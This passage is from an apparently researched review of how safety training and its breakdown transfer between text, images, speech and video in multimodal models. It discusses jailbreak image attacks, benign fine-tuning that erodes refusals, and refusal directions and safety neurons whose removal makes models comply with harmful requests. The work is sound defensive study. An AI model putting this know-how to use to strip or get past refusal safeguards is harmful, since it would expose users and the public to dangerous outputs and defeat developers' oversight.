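Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences between models in transfer from images to text mainly to how each model combines the two. They argue that InstructBLIP's narrow Q-Former ties the modalities tightly together, while LLaVA's simple projection lets the backbone develop separate ways of handling them. If they are right, this supports the view that a model's design determines how much transfers.

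The reported numbers don't clearly support this claim. The transfer ratio here is the drop in attack success on typed requests divided by the drop on JailBreakV, the kind of image attack used in training.

| Model | Ratio by phrase matching | Ratio by Llama-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| InstructBLIP | 1.03 | 0.49 |
| IDEFICS | 0.89 | 1.08 |

Transfer was about twice as high in InstructBLIP as in LLaVA when measured by phrase matching. When measured by Llama-Guard, it was nearly the same in those two models and much higher in IDEFICS. InstructBLIP's Llama-Guard ratio is especially uncertain because only 11 of its 72 typed answers were unsafe before training.

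Results also varied between runs. In a second experiment with the same data and only the backbone trained, IDEFICS failed to refuse 4.2% of the typed requests, down from 31.9% in the first. LLaVA's rate rose only from 40.3% to 44.4%. Because the rate for one model differed by 28 points between experiments, it is risky to explain differences between models from one or two runs of each.

The second experiment included runs that trained only the encoder or only the connector. For LLaVA and IDEFICS, these runs did not change the answers to typed requests, as expected if typed requests bypass those parts. But when the researchers trained only InstructBLIP's connector, its rate of unsafe answers to typed requests rose from 15.3% to 27.8%. This may be because the software supplied a blank picture with each typed request. If so, the test that appeared to show transfer to text in InstructBLIP was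 partly a test on images.

The models also differ in how they were trained. InstructBLIP's developers kept its backbone frozen when they added images, whereas LLaVA's developers retrained theirs. LLaVA's backbone could therefore have learned to respond differently to images in a way that InstructBLIP's could not, regardless of the connector. Isolating the connector's effect would require building models with different connectors but the same backbone, encoder and training data. All three models date from 2023, and Balaji and colleagues leave larger and natively multimodal models for future work.

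### How deep the repair goes

Balaji and colleagues then showed the text-unlearned models new typographic images in 11 styles, including role-play, foreign languages and encoded text. Between 58% and 69% of the answers contained no refusal phrase, which they report as the share of suppressed behaviour that the attacks recovered. Llama-Guard judged 16% to 39% of the answers unsafe. The paper gives no results for the same images before unlearning, so we can't tell from either figure how much of the behaviour came back.

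The two judges' scores differ partly because the unlearned models often produced nonsense. In examples recorded after a modified form of unlearning, LLaVA kept repeating the question or claiming not to understand it. Phrase matching counted these answers as successful attacks, although they contained nothing dangerous. Llama-Guard instead undercounted harmful answers, missing 74% of those that human judges considered unsafe after unlearning. The true rate of harmful answers probably lies between the two scores.

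Even with that uncertainty, the results contrast sharply with those on FigStep, which also uses typographic images. The text-unlearned models resisted FigStep's standard format but often failed when the request took a less familiar form. This suggests that unlearning changed how readily they answered recognisable requests but left much of the harmful knowledge in place. The failures may not reflect a gap between text and images, because the same role-play or encoded requests might also have worked when typed, a comparison Balaji and colleagues didn't report.

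Their measurements inside the models are consistent with a shallow change. Text unlearning altered roughly the last eight layers most. In LLaVA, the internal representations of harmful images stayed almost the same (a similarity of 0.95, where 1 means no change), although its FigStep rate fell from 86% to 1%. The training seems to have changed what the backbone does with an image late in processing, but not much about how it represents the image. In GLM-5.2, Lee and colleagues found that image and text vectors were also most alike in the last layers.

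### From removing harm to adding it

Harmful fine-tuning makes harmful answers more probable, and the first term of the unlearning formula makes them less probable. For a very small training step, this makes them exact opposites. Let m be the log-probability of a harmful answer to an image request. A small change Δθ in the weights changes m by approximately

$$\Delta m \approx \nabla m \cdot \Delta\theta,$$

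so reversing the step reverses the effect. If a small step against harmful text answers also makes harmful answers to images less likely, the same step in the other direction must make them more likely.

The experiments involved far more training than one small step, and the formula has two other terms. Chakraborty and colleagues provide some evidence that the first term matters. On the same FigStep images, unlearning reduced LLaVA-1.5's rate on Jailbreak in Pieces to 28.5%, while refusal training, which lacks that term, reduced it only to 61.1%. They suggest that refusal training makes a model memorise particular requests and their answers, whereas pushing it away from harmful answers generalises better. But refusal training also lacked the third term, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the first.

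Over longer training, unlearning and harmful fine-tuning stop being symmetric. Unlearning can always make a harmful answer less probable, and the model may end up producing gibberish. Gibberish counts as safe in every modality, which exaggerates how well the repair transfers. It doesn't count as a success for harmful fine-tuning if the judge requires a coherent and useful answer. The 90% reductions in image attacks after text unlearning therefore don't predict 90% damage from harmful text.

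Harmful fine-tuning on text may also transfer to images more easily than safety fine-tuning does, as seems to happen between languages. A model has to recognise the danger in a photograph in order to refuse, and text training may not teach it that, whereas harmful training only has to make it more willing to answer.

The unlearning results suggest that harmful text training would weaken safety on images, but they don't show by how much. The damage should be greatest when the request reaches the model as words, whether typed beside a picture or written inside one. The effect on refusals of dangerous photographs paired with neutral questions is harder to predict. Older LLaVA models had few such refusals to lose, but Qwen2-VL's gains on VLSBench suggest that text training can affect them in newer models. If so, harmful text could probably weaken them. An insurer that fine-tunes its model only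 on written claims should therefore repeat its image safety tests as well as its text ones.

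## The same training data as speech and as text

A recording and its transcript contain the same words, so speech allows a cleaner test of cross-modal transfer than pictures do. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh et al., 2026) fine-tuned two speech models on the same harmless questions and answers, once as audio and once as text, then played them harmful requests. Training on the text made one model refuse more of the spoken requests and the other refuse far fewer.

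### One set of questions in two forms

The two models were Audio Flamingo 3, from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, and Qwen2.5-Omni, from Alibaba's Qwen Team. The training data came from SD-QA, a set of 6,083 factual questions recorded in 11 English accents by native speakers. A typical question asks when the polio vaccine was developed.

Earlier work on text models had found that harmless examples do more damage when they resemble harmful ones. Roh and colleagues therefore ranked the questions by their closeness to harmful requests. A text model called Sentence-BERT turned each transcript into a vector b and each harmful request into a vector h. The score for question i was its cosine distance to the nearest harmful request:

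$$d_{\min}(i) = \min_j \left(1 - \frac{b_i \cdot h_j}{\lVert b_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert}\right)$$

The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so a smaller distance means a closer match. The researchers fine-tuned on the 25%, 50% or 75% of questions closest to harmful requests. Even the closest questions are innocent. One is about which organisation the 9/11 attackers belonged to, and its nearest harmful request, at a distance of 0.409, is about how terrorists could infiltrate a government agency.

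Both runs used LoRA to change only the backbone, and each model's LoRA configuration was the same for speech and text. The audio encoder stayed frozen, so a spoken request produced the same encoder output before and after fine-tuning. If the model answered a request it had previously refused, the cause had to be in the backbone. Gulati and Raval's experiment on Gemma leaves unclear whether the cause was in the backbone.

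Both fine-tuned versions of each model were tested on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, read aloud by a synthetic voice. Because the test was the same, a difference in their scores should come from the training.

### Opposite results in two models

The table gives the percentage of the 520 spoken requests that succeeded after training on the closest 25% of questions, with the count in brackets.

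| Model | Before | After text training | After speech training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69 (40) | 2.12 (11) | 20.19 (105) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 (1) | 16.35 (85) | 9.42 (49) |

Training Audio Flamingo 3 on transcripts did not weaken its refusals of spoken requests, as the separate-regions view predicts, and made the model a little safer. The results for Qwen2.5-Omni are much harder to reconcile with that view, because training on transcripts, which contain no audio, weakened its refusals of spoken requests more than training on the recordings did. An insurer choosing between recorded customer calls and their transcripts therefore couldn't assume that either would be safer to train on.

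The pattern was similar when the researchers used more of the questions. Text training always lowered Audio Flamingo 3's rate, and it usually damaged Qwen2.5-Omni more than speech training did. But the size of these effects may depend a good deal on chance. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, repeated harmless fine-tuning of text models with three random seeds. The share of harmful requests answered differed between seeds by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. The 7-point gap between Qwen2.5-Omni's two runs is therefore weak evidence that text training harms it more. The rise from one successful request to 85 is better evidence that text training can damage refusals of speech.

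The choice of questions mattered as much as whether they were spoken or written. When Roh and colleagues trained Audio Flamingo 3 on recordings of the 25% of questions farthest from harmful requests, its rate fell to 3.27%, not far above the result for text. So speech training doesn't weaken this model's refusals in general. The closest 75% and the farthest 75% of the questions share two thirds of their content, but training on the closest produced a rate of 32.12%, compared with 2.31% for the farthest. Either the closest quarter is unusually damaging or the results vary a lot between runs.

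Qwen2.5-Omni's results also depended on the dataset. Speech training on two other question sets raised its rate to only 1.15–1.54%. The comparison between speech and text training covers only SD-QA, so the reversal between the two models may not hold for other data.

A third model, Kimi-Audio, shows that the sound itself can matter. Its public fine-tuning code requires audio, so there is no text run to compare. Speech training on the closest 25% of SD-QA raised its rate from 4.62% to 87.12%. When the researchers added noise to the same recordings, leaving the words and answers unchanged, the rate after training was 0.96% with café noise and 18.46% with traffic noise. With images, the answers seem to matter more than the pictures, but Kimi-Audio's result is a reason not to assume the same of speech. The researchers call this part of their work exploratory.

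### Do the connectors explain the difference?

Roh and colleagues attribute the opposite results to how each model passes sound into its backbone. They argue that Audio Flamingo 3's connector compresses speech into a narrow region far from the text on which the backbone learned to refuse. Training on recordings damages the model's handling of that region, but training on transcripts does not. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the encoder's output reaches the backbone unmodified, so speech and text overlap and training on either affects both. Training on text does more damage because it changes the region where the refusals were learned.

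This is the most specific version of the view that a model's design determines how much transfers, and it fits all four results. But two models can differ in many ways, and a similar argument about connectors was already doubtful for unlearning in image models.

The description of Qwen2.5-Omni as a simple pass-through is also doubtful. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the developers first trained an adapter between the audio encoder and a fixed backbone, then the encoder, and later all the model's parameters. The encoder started as Whisper-large-v3, a speech recognition model, but this training changed it, so the backbone no longer receives Whisper's original output.

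Audio Flamingo 3 began with the same encoder. *Audio Flamingo 3* (Goel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes retraining it on captions of speech, sounds and music. The number of vectors was then halved from 50 to 25 per second, and these were passed through adaptor layers, which *TEMPO* (2026) describes as a two-layer network. That leaves one vector for every 40 milliseconds of sound, the same as in Qwen2.5-Omni. If Audio Flamingo 3 compresses speech more, its vectors would have to be more similar to one another, since it keeps just as many per second.

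Both models also started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 backbone, which makes them a better comparison than most pairs, but their later training was very different. Qwen2.5-Omni's second stage added 1.2 trillion tokens of image, video and audio data, along with plain text, and its final instruction training mixed typed and spoken conversations. Audio Flamingo 3 had five training stages, devoted largely to understanding audio. Training on the same kinds of request in both forms could have led Qwen2.5-Omni's backbone to represent speech and text similarly, regardless of its connector's effect.

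Roh and colleagues also fine-tuned the two models with different settings. They used a learning rate of 0.0001 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.00002 for Audio Flamingo 3, with LoRA ranks of 8 and 16, respectively. Qwen2.5-Omni's learning rate was five times higher, which could help explain why transcripts damaged it but not Audio Flamingo 3. The learning rate can't explain why recordings damaged Audio Flamingo 3 and transcripts didn't, because it was the same for both.

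The models' original behavior may explain another part of the contrast. Audio Flamingo 3 originally answered 40 of the requests, so training could make it noticeably safer, whereas Qwen2.5-Omni answered only one and could hardly improve.

*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) gives the connector argument some indirect support. Foo and Lee compared 588 spoken harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subjects. At each layer, they calculated the difference between the two sets' average activations, removed that direction, and measured how far the model's first word shifted from refusal ("I'm sorry") towards compliance ("Sure"). In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the direction at layer 16 lowered the margin of refusal over compliance by 7.10, from an average of 6.85 to slightly below zero. A direction calculated from typed requests had 99% as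 much effect on spoken ones. Speech and text seem to depend on nearly the same refusal signal in this model, as Roh and colleagues' explanation requires.

Foo and Lee did not try the text-derived direction on Audio Flamingo 3. If that model's connector keeps speech far from text, the direction should have much less effect there. Trying it would be a good test of the explanation and would need no fine-tuning.

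The refusal signal does not appear to be in the connector. Removing the equivalent direction from Qwen2.5-Omni's connector changed the margin by only 0.013, and the effects were also small in three other speech models with different connectors. In all five models tested, the largest effects were in the middle or late layers of the backbone. So if the connector determines how training transfers, it probably does so by controlling where speech ends up in the backbone. These tests removed only a few directions, though, so they could have missed a more complicated signal. The effect of 7.10 at layer 16 is also partly due to phrasing, because the harmless requests came from templates. With naturally worded ones, it fell to 1.79, still far more than at an early layer.

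### Recognising harm without refusing it

Roh and colleagues also looked at what the fine-tuning had changed inside the backbone. They played the 520 harmful requests to each original model and separated those it refused, R, from those it answered, C. At each layer, the refusal direction was the difference between the average activations of the two groups, taken at the last position before the answer:

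$$r = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} h(x) - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} h(x)$$

The direction r was scaled to length 1 and kept fixed. The dot product of a fine-tuned model's activation with r then measures how much of the original refusal signal remains.

In the original Audio Flamingo 3, the average signal at layer 26 was about 186. Speech training on the closest 25% of questions reduced it to about 34, and on 75% to about 8. Text training on the closest 25% left it near its original level. The signal therefore closely followed the change in refusals.

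The measurements for Qwen2.5-Omni are much less reliable. The original model answered only one of the 520 requests, so the second average is a single activation. Anything peculiar to that request, such as its subject or length, becomes part of the supposed refusal direction. Averaging over 40 requests, as for Audio Flamingo 3, reduces such random variation by a factor of about six (the square root of 40).

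These measurements also fit the behaviour less well. The signal at layer 26 fell from about 310 to 37 after speech training and to 42 after text training. The loss at this layer was therefore slightly smaller after text training, although Roh and colleagues describe it as deeper, which would match the higher rate of harmful answers. Foo and Lee's direction, which is based on hundreds of requests in each group, would be a better choice for repeating the measurement.

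Roh and colleagues conclude from these results and the frozen encoder that the models still detect harmful content but have stopped refusing it. The encoder is weak evidence for this. It preserves the sounds and words of a request, but judging that a request for a poison recipe is dangerous could depend on the backbone, which the training changed. A weaker refusal signal is also inconclusive, because a model that no longer recognized the danger would also be less likely to refuse.

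Research on text models makes the conclusion more plausible. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found two signals at different positions in the input. Activations at the end of the user's request cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the whole input, after the markers that hand the turn to the model, cluster by whether the model will refuse. To check the difference, the researchers took harmless requests and added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness signal changed the model's reply from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal signal generally left it at "No".

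Roh and colleagues measured only the position just before the answer, where refusal shows. Cao and colleagues measured both that position and the end of the request in 138 versions of eight text models, each fine-tuned on harmless data. For each original model, they trained a simple classifier to separate harmful requests from harmless ones by their activations, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They measured the separation by d′, as above for XSTest. Among the 84 versions whose refusals had clearly weakened, the median separation was 103% of the original at the end of the request and 38% just before the answer.

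One request was for tools to collect email addresses from websites. On a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 in the original model and the average harmful one scores 1, this request scored 0.84 at its final word before fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards. Just before the answer, fine-tuning lowered the score from 0.65 to 0.01, and the fine-tuned model supplied the tools.

The separation at the request was less complete for requests from other collections, where the weakened models kept a median of 84%. A classifier also shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the model may not use it. Even so, these results contradict Roh and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning overwrites both detection and refusal in text models, unlike in speech models. Detection survived every time in Cao and colleagues' text models. Losing refusals while still detecting harm is probably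 a common effect of harmless fine-tuning, whatever the modality.

This helps explain how damage could spread from text to speech without any change in what a model understands. If spoken and typed requests lead to the same final step before the answer, training that weakens this step would affect both. Applying the classifier to spoken requests in the fine-tuned Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni would test this properly. Asking the models whether each request could cause harm would be a simpler check.

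### A written instruction restores most refusals

Roh and colleagues then gave badly damaged versions of the three models a short written instruction to refuse anything illegal, harmful, unethical or dangerous, without training them further.

| Model | AdvBench, without instruction | AdvBench, with instruction | SafetyBench, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 65.58% | 0.00% | 0.43% |
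| Audio Flamingo 3 | 24.42% | 0.00% | 5.86% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 30.09% | 0.58% | 5.92% |

On SafetyBench, a broader set of 939 harmful requests, the rates were between about 18% and 25% without the instruction. With it, Qwen2.5-Omni's rate was 5.92%, still above the 3.41% it scored before fine-tuning.

The models must have kept some ability to refuse spoken requests, because the instruction contains no examples of how to refuse. It is less certain that they could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because the researchers did not report how often the models refused harmless requests when given the instruction.

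In Audio Flamingo 3, a typed instruction cut the success rate of AdvBench's spoken requests from 24.42% to zero, so text can strongly influence how the model responds to speech. This counts against the idea that the model's connector isolates speech from text. The idea could still hold if training on speech and training on text change different weights, while the model can use both speech and text when it answers. But that would be a claim about how the training updates interact, and the position of the speech vectors alone doesn't establish it.

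A developer whose harmless fine-tuning has accidentally weakened refusals can easily repair them by adding the instruction. It offers little protection when users control the instructions or run the model themselves, because they can leave it out.

### Speech training and typed requests

Roh and colleagues tested safety only with spoken requests, in both the main experiments and the appendices. Their results therefore show whether the effects of text training carry over to speech, but not whether the effects of speech training carry over to text. A full transfer ratio can't be calculated in either direction, because that requires testing each fine-tuned model in both modalities. Adding the text tests would be easy, since AdvBench's 520 requests were text before the researchers converted them to speech.

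Qwen2.5-Omni is the more likely of the two to show such transfer. Foo and Lee calculated a refusal direction from speech, and removing it while the model processed text had 0.73 times the effect of removing the text-derived direction. Speech training that weakens this direction would probably also weaken some refusals of typed requests. However, fine-tuning is a different intervention from removing a direction, and a change in the refusal margin doesn't always change the answer. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but none of the refusals by DeSTA2.5, another speech model, even though its margin changed by a similar amount.

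DeSTA2.5's developers kept its backbone frozen while adding speech. Further speech training with the backbone still frozen could not change the model's answers to typed requests.

Other recent studies compare how speech models respond to spoken and written requests, but do not fine-tune the models. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that most such models inherit their safety from text-only training of the backbone, and that a change in the voice or sound may lead them to comply with a spoken request they would refuse in writing. But *VoxSafeBench* (2026) reports that models still frequently refuse openly harmful requests in audio, and that Google's Gemini models refuse them more often in audio than in text. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), Phi4 gives more toxic answers to speech and Qwen2 to text, though the gaps are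 small. Models that already refuse harmful requests reliably in both forms would be the best subjects for the missing test, because both scores would have room to worsen.

No published study seems to have fine-tuned a model on video and then checked its refusals of typed requests, or done the reverse. However, D'Incà and colleagues used a refusal signal derived from text to increase Qwen3-VL's refusals of harmful video requests by 59.4 percentage points, which suggests that text and video share some protection.

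## What neurons and activations show about shared refusals

Studies of a model's internals can show whether it relies on the same parts to refuse typed requests and harmful pictures. In most of ten recent models, disabling a small set of neurons behind text refusals also removed some refusals of harmful pictures. This suggests that damage to one kind of refusal could spread to the other, but none of these studies applied harmful fine-tuning.

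### Why pictures get past text refusals

Older vision-language models had weak defences against harmful pictures even before further fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues compared toxic pictures and captions in Qwen-VL-Chat, LLaVA-1.6 and InstructBLIP. LLaVA-1.6 avoided a toxic answer for 51.9% of gun captions but 2.0% of gun pictures, and InstructBLIP did so for 39.3% of the captions and 0.8% of the pictures. None of the three models avoided a toxic answer for more than 5.7% of the pictures on any of the seven subjects.

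To explain the gap, Xu and colleagues first located the layers where refusals of text begin. A backbone converts the activations of its last layer into probabilities for the next word. They applied the same conversion to every earlier layer and looked for the first one where words such as "sorry" gained more probability than any others. Attention to the toxic words in the caption peaked around these layers, and hiding the words there reduced refusals more than hiding them at other layers.

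In some layers, a picture's activations differ too much from its caption's, and Xu and colleagues think this keeps the model from detecting the danger. When they added the caption's average activation to the picture's, the models avoided many more toxic answers, especially when the change was in the layers where refusals begin.

That repair is weaker evidence than it seems because the added activations also carry the caption's meaning, so the model may have refused the caption rather than the picture. The same problem affects the model retrained to bring images and captions closer together, because it could receive a related text with each picture, drawn from a collection that included 5,000 toxic texts. Without these texts, it was still safer than an ordinary LLaVA-1.5, so the retraining seems to account for some of the improvement.

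Liu, Shang and colleagues found a similar shift when harmful text came with a harmless image. They used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 malicious requests paired with ordinary photographs, and compared the models' answers with and without an image. The table gives the percentage of answers that another model classified as unsafe.

| Model | Text alone | With photograph | With blank image | With photograph, after correction |
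|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.91 | 61.53 | 56.87 | 3.15 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.68 | 31.80 | 38.51 | 0.79 |
| ShareGPT4V | 4.13 | 57.09 | 52.36 | 1.46 |

A blank image did about as much harm as a photograph, so the image's content hardly mattered. The activations just before the answer also formed separate clusters for requests with and without an image.

The correction moves the activations back towards the text cluster while the model is running, without any training:

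$$h_{\text{corrected}} = h_{\text{photo}} + (h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{blank}}).$$

Here h is the activation at the last input position. Its three versions come from the request with its photograph, with no image, and with a meaningless image. Correcting every layer worked best. When the researchers used one average correction for the whole dataset and applied it only to layers 5 to 24, LLaVA-1.5-7B still gave unsafe answers to 16.94% of the requests.

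Since the correction doesn't change the weights, LLaVA must have kept much of its ability to refuse these requests after learning to handle images. The image seems to have prevented the model from using that ability. If so, harmful fine-tuning on text could weaken refusals both with and without an image, because less of the ability would be left for the correction to restore.

The correction may do more than cancel the effect of the image. On a second dataset of jailbreak prompts, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 12.73% of requests as text, 21.52% with a photograph and 4.55% after the correction. The corrected rate is far below the text-only rate, which suggests that the correction makes the model more likely to refuse in general. Scores on ordinary image questions barely changed after the correction, but those questions don't test whether the model now refuses harmless requests that sound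 dangerous.

Newer models are also much less sensitive to an attached image. Li and colleagues found that adding a blank image changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 90.7% to 85.2%, and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 97.0% to 98.5%. The large shift in LLaVA is therefore a poor guide to how an attached image affects current models.

### A search for safety neurons

Li and colleagues looked for the neurons that cause refusals in ten vision-language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. A neuron here is a single number that a layer computes, and each model has about a million candidates. They searched once with typed requests and once with pictures.

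1. **Sort requests by what the model does.** The researchers kept harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. In the picture version, every image came with the same neutral question, which asked for the steps of the activity shown. Sorting by behaviour should keep the search from picking out neurons that merely respond to weapons or alarming words.
2. **Screen with a probe.** A probe is a simple classifier that tries to tell the two groups apart from the model's activations. This left 1,800 to 2,300 candidates per model, and the strongest 500 went on to the next step.
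3. **Test each neuron's effect.** The researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its average on harmless requests, then measured how much less likely the model was to begin its answer with a refusal. They averaged the drop over 250 harmful requests and kept neurons whose effect stood out clearly from that of 300 control neurons.
4. **Disable the neurons found and search again.** Other neurons can take over when one stops working, so a single search may miss these backups. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons.

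The search found 48 to 130 safety neurons for text in each model, but only 0 to 9 for pictures. Some of the gap may come from the method. Testing neurons one at a time can miss a refusal that depends on hundreds of neurons with small effects. The test also counts only standard refusal openings, so it would miss a refusal that comes after a description of the picture. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused only 5.7% of the harmful pictures used in the search, so there were few refusals to trace to neurons.

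### What happened without the text neurons

Li and colleagues then disabled all of a model's text safety neurons at once by holding each at its average activation on harmless inputs. They tested 472 harmful requests with no image and with seven kinds of image, and they tested harmful pictures with the neutral question. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a refusal. The table gives the refusal rates before the neurons were disabled, as percentages, and the changes afterward, in percentage points.

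| Model | Text neurons | Visual neurons | Harmful text, before | Change | Harmful picture, before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 1 | 84.8 | −72.0 | 62.1 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | 4 | 93.0 | −87.0 | 56.3 | −26.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | 3 | 98.3 | −11.1 | 89.2 | −14.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 | 1 | 97.0 | −27.0 | 88.7 | −25.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 9 | 98.3 | −8.0 | 93.4 | −32.7 |
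| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 | 8 | 97.9 | −40.0 | 50.8 | −9.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 | 5 | 88.3 | −43.1 | 57.8 | −13.6 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | 9 | 89.3 | −48.9 | 55.4 | −24.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 | 0 | 98.4 | −26.7 | 89.1 | −26.4 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 | 0 | 72.5 | −65.0 | 10.4 | +0.2 |

On average, refusals fell by 43 points for harmful text and 20 points for harmful pictures. The models did not become generally less capable. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested.

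The averages understate the effect on pictures in the safest models, because several of the others refused few pictures to begin with. The four models that originally refused more than 88% of the harmful pictures were Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-32B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B, and their refusals fell by an average of 25 points for pictures and 18 for text. This suggests that in models that reliably refuse harmful pictures, the text neurons matter at least as much for pictures as for text.

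Across all ten models, disabling the text neurons removed about 30% of the original refusals of harmful pictures and 47% of the original refusals of harmful text. The remaining refusals must depend on something else, such as neurons the search missed.

Some of these neurons control the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. On a separate set of typed requests, disabling the neurons in Qwen3.5-9B reduced stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot" by 30.5 points, but refusals as judged by GPT-4o fell by only 7.5 points. The figures in the table are based on GPT-4o's judgement, so they should mostly reflect changes in compliance rather than wording.

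If harmful fine-tuning damages the parts of the model that contain these neurons, it should weaken refusals of typed requests, with or without an image, and some refusals of harmful pictures. This should hold whether the training examples are text or images.

### Disabling neurons is not fine-tuning

Disabling a neuron holds its activation at a constant value for every request, without changing any weights. Fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights, and the training examples determine which ones. It could leave every safety neuron in place but change their inputs or how later layers use their outputs. It could also teach the model to comply only when a picture is present, which disabling neurons can't reproduce.

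*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* provides the closest direct comparison. The researchers identified safety neurons in Qwen3-VL-8B. In one test they disabled these neurons, and in another they trained only these neurons to make the model refuse. They repeated both tests with an equal number of random neurons. The table gives attack success rates (%) for requests whose danger is mainly in the image or mainly in the text.

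| Version of the model | Danger mainly in image | Danger mainly in text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.7 | 19.6 |
| Random neurons disabled | 26.1 | 20.7 |
| Safety neurons disabled | 51.2 | 58.4 |
| Random neurons trained | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| Safety neurons trained | 6.2 | 5.5 |

Disabling the random neurons had little effect on refusals, yet training them made the model nearly as safe as training the safety neurons did. Training can therefore change refusals through neurons that had little effect on them before. Harmful fine-tuning could presumably weaken refusals in the same way, which would fit Poppi and colleagues' results across languages, where freezing the shared weights didn't prevent the damage.

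The choice of neurons mattered more in *SafeNexus*. Training random neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni reduced the average attack success rate from 29.1% to 21.0%, while training the selected neurons reduced it to 4.6%. Its training was also gentler, with a sixth of the learning rate and three passes through the data instead of five. Perhaps only stronger training can give random neurons a new role. If harmful fine-tuning works the same way, a map of safety neurons would predict the effects of light fine-tuning better than those of heavy fine-tuning.

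### Is image safety really diffuse?

Li and colleagues conclude that text safety is concentrated in a few places, while image safety is "diffuse", or spread over many. Besides the neuron counts, they rely on a test of directions in the activations. At a chosen layer, they found the directions that best separate harmful inputs from harmless ones, then removed the first k of them:

$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (h \cdot v_i)\, v_i.$$

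If refusals depend on a few directions, removing those should eliminate most refusals, and removing more should have little further effect. The table shows the change in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate, in percentage points. The random columns show the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen directions.

| Directions removed | Text | Text, random | Pictures | Pictures, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
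| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

Li and colleagues point out that the text effect levels off after five directions are removed, while the picture effect keeps growing. But removing those five directions lowered text refusals by only 5 points, so they can't contain most of what the model needs to refuse. Earlier work they cite traced refusals in language models to a single direction, which suggests that this test missed the important direction or that later layers made up for its removal.

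A single direction lowered picture refusals by 30 points, and 50 directions lowered them by 53. After subtracting the effect of random directions, the drops were 25 and 28 points. In this model, picture refusals look more concentrated than text refusals on the directions test.

Other models fit the paper's description better. In Qwen3-VL-2B, removing five directions cut picture refusals by 7 points, and removing 50 cut them by 42. In GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, removing five directions cut text refusals by 48 points, and removing 50 cut them by only 52. But the paper gives random-direction results only for Qwen2.5-VL, where removing any 50 directions had a large effect on picture refusals. Some of the larger drop in Qwen3-VL-2B could also come from the number of directions removed, rather than which ones. The test also counted only stock phrases, so it can't show whether a model stopped refusing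 or just refused in different words.

The visual neurons' effect on refusals may not extend beyond the picture collection used to find them. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the search found only one such neuron. Disabling it reduced refusals by 40 points on held-out pictures from that collection but had no overall effect on pictures from outside it. Among those outside pictures, refusals rose by 6.8 points for harmful ones shown with the neutral question.

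A 40-point effect from one neuron is concentrated. Li and colleagues suggest that such neurons respond to surface features of the original pictures, 82.5% of which came from a single source. A model might have many such narrow triggers, each responding to a certain kind of picture. Harmful fine-tuning on images could then remove some triggers and leave others, so a test on one collection of pictures might miss the damage.

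Two other studies, however, found safety neurons that text and images share. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement* puts the overlap at about 70–80% within each language. *SafeNexus* reports only a partial overlap, but disabling the neurons common to text, images and audio raised the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-Omni from 29.7% to 52.1% on one set of image-and-text requests. Disabling random neurons raised it only to 30.7%.

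The studies disagree partly because they chose neurons differently. These two took the 3% of neurons in each layer with the largest estimated influence on harmful requests, dropped those equally prominent on harmless ones, and tested the rest as a group. Li and colleagues required each neuron to have a clear effect alone, which would exclude neurons that are weak individually but have a clear effect together. Image safety could therefore be spread across many weak neurons and still be largely shared with text.

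The text that accompanied the images may also have inflated the overlap. To find safety neurons, *SafeNexus* put a typed warning that the request was unsafe before every harmful request, but not before the harmless ones. Neurons that respond to the warning would therefore appear as safety neurons in all three modalities. In the other study, the image-dominant and text-dominant requests all combined a picture with typed words. Li and colleagues' fixed, neutral question isolates the picture better.

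*SafeNexus* also tests transfer to a new modality. The researchers trained the shared neurons on refusals of harmful requests that combined text, images and audio, then tested the model on video. Qwen2.5-Omni's attack success rate on one set of video requests fell from 33.4% to 6.2%, and the model refused harmless text requests about as often as before. This shows that safety training can extend to a type of input missing from the training data, although video is an easier test than an entirely unfamiliar kind of input because it is a series of images.

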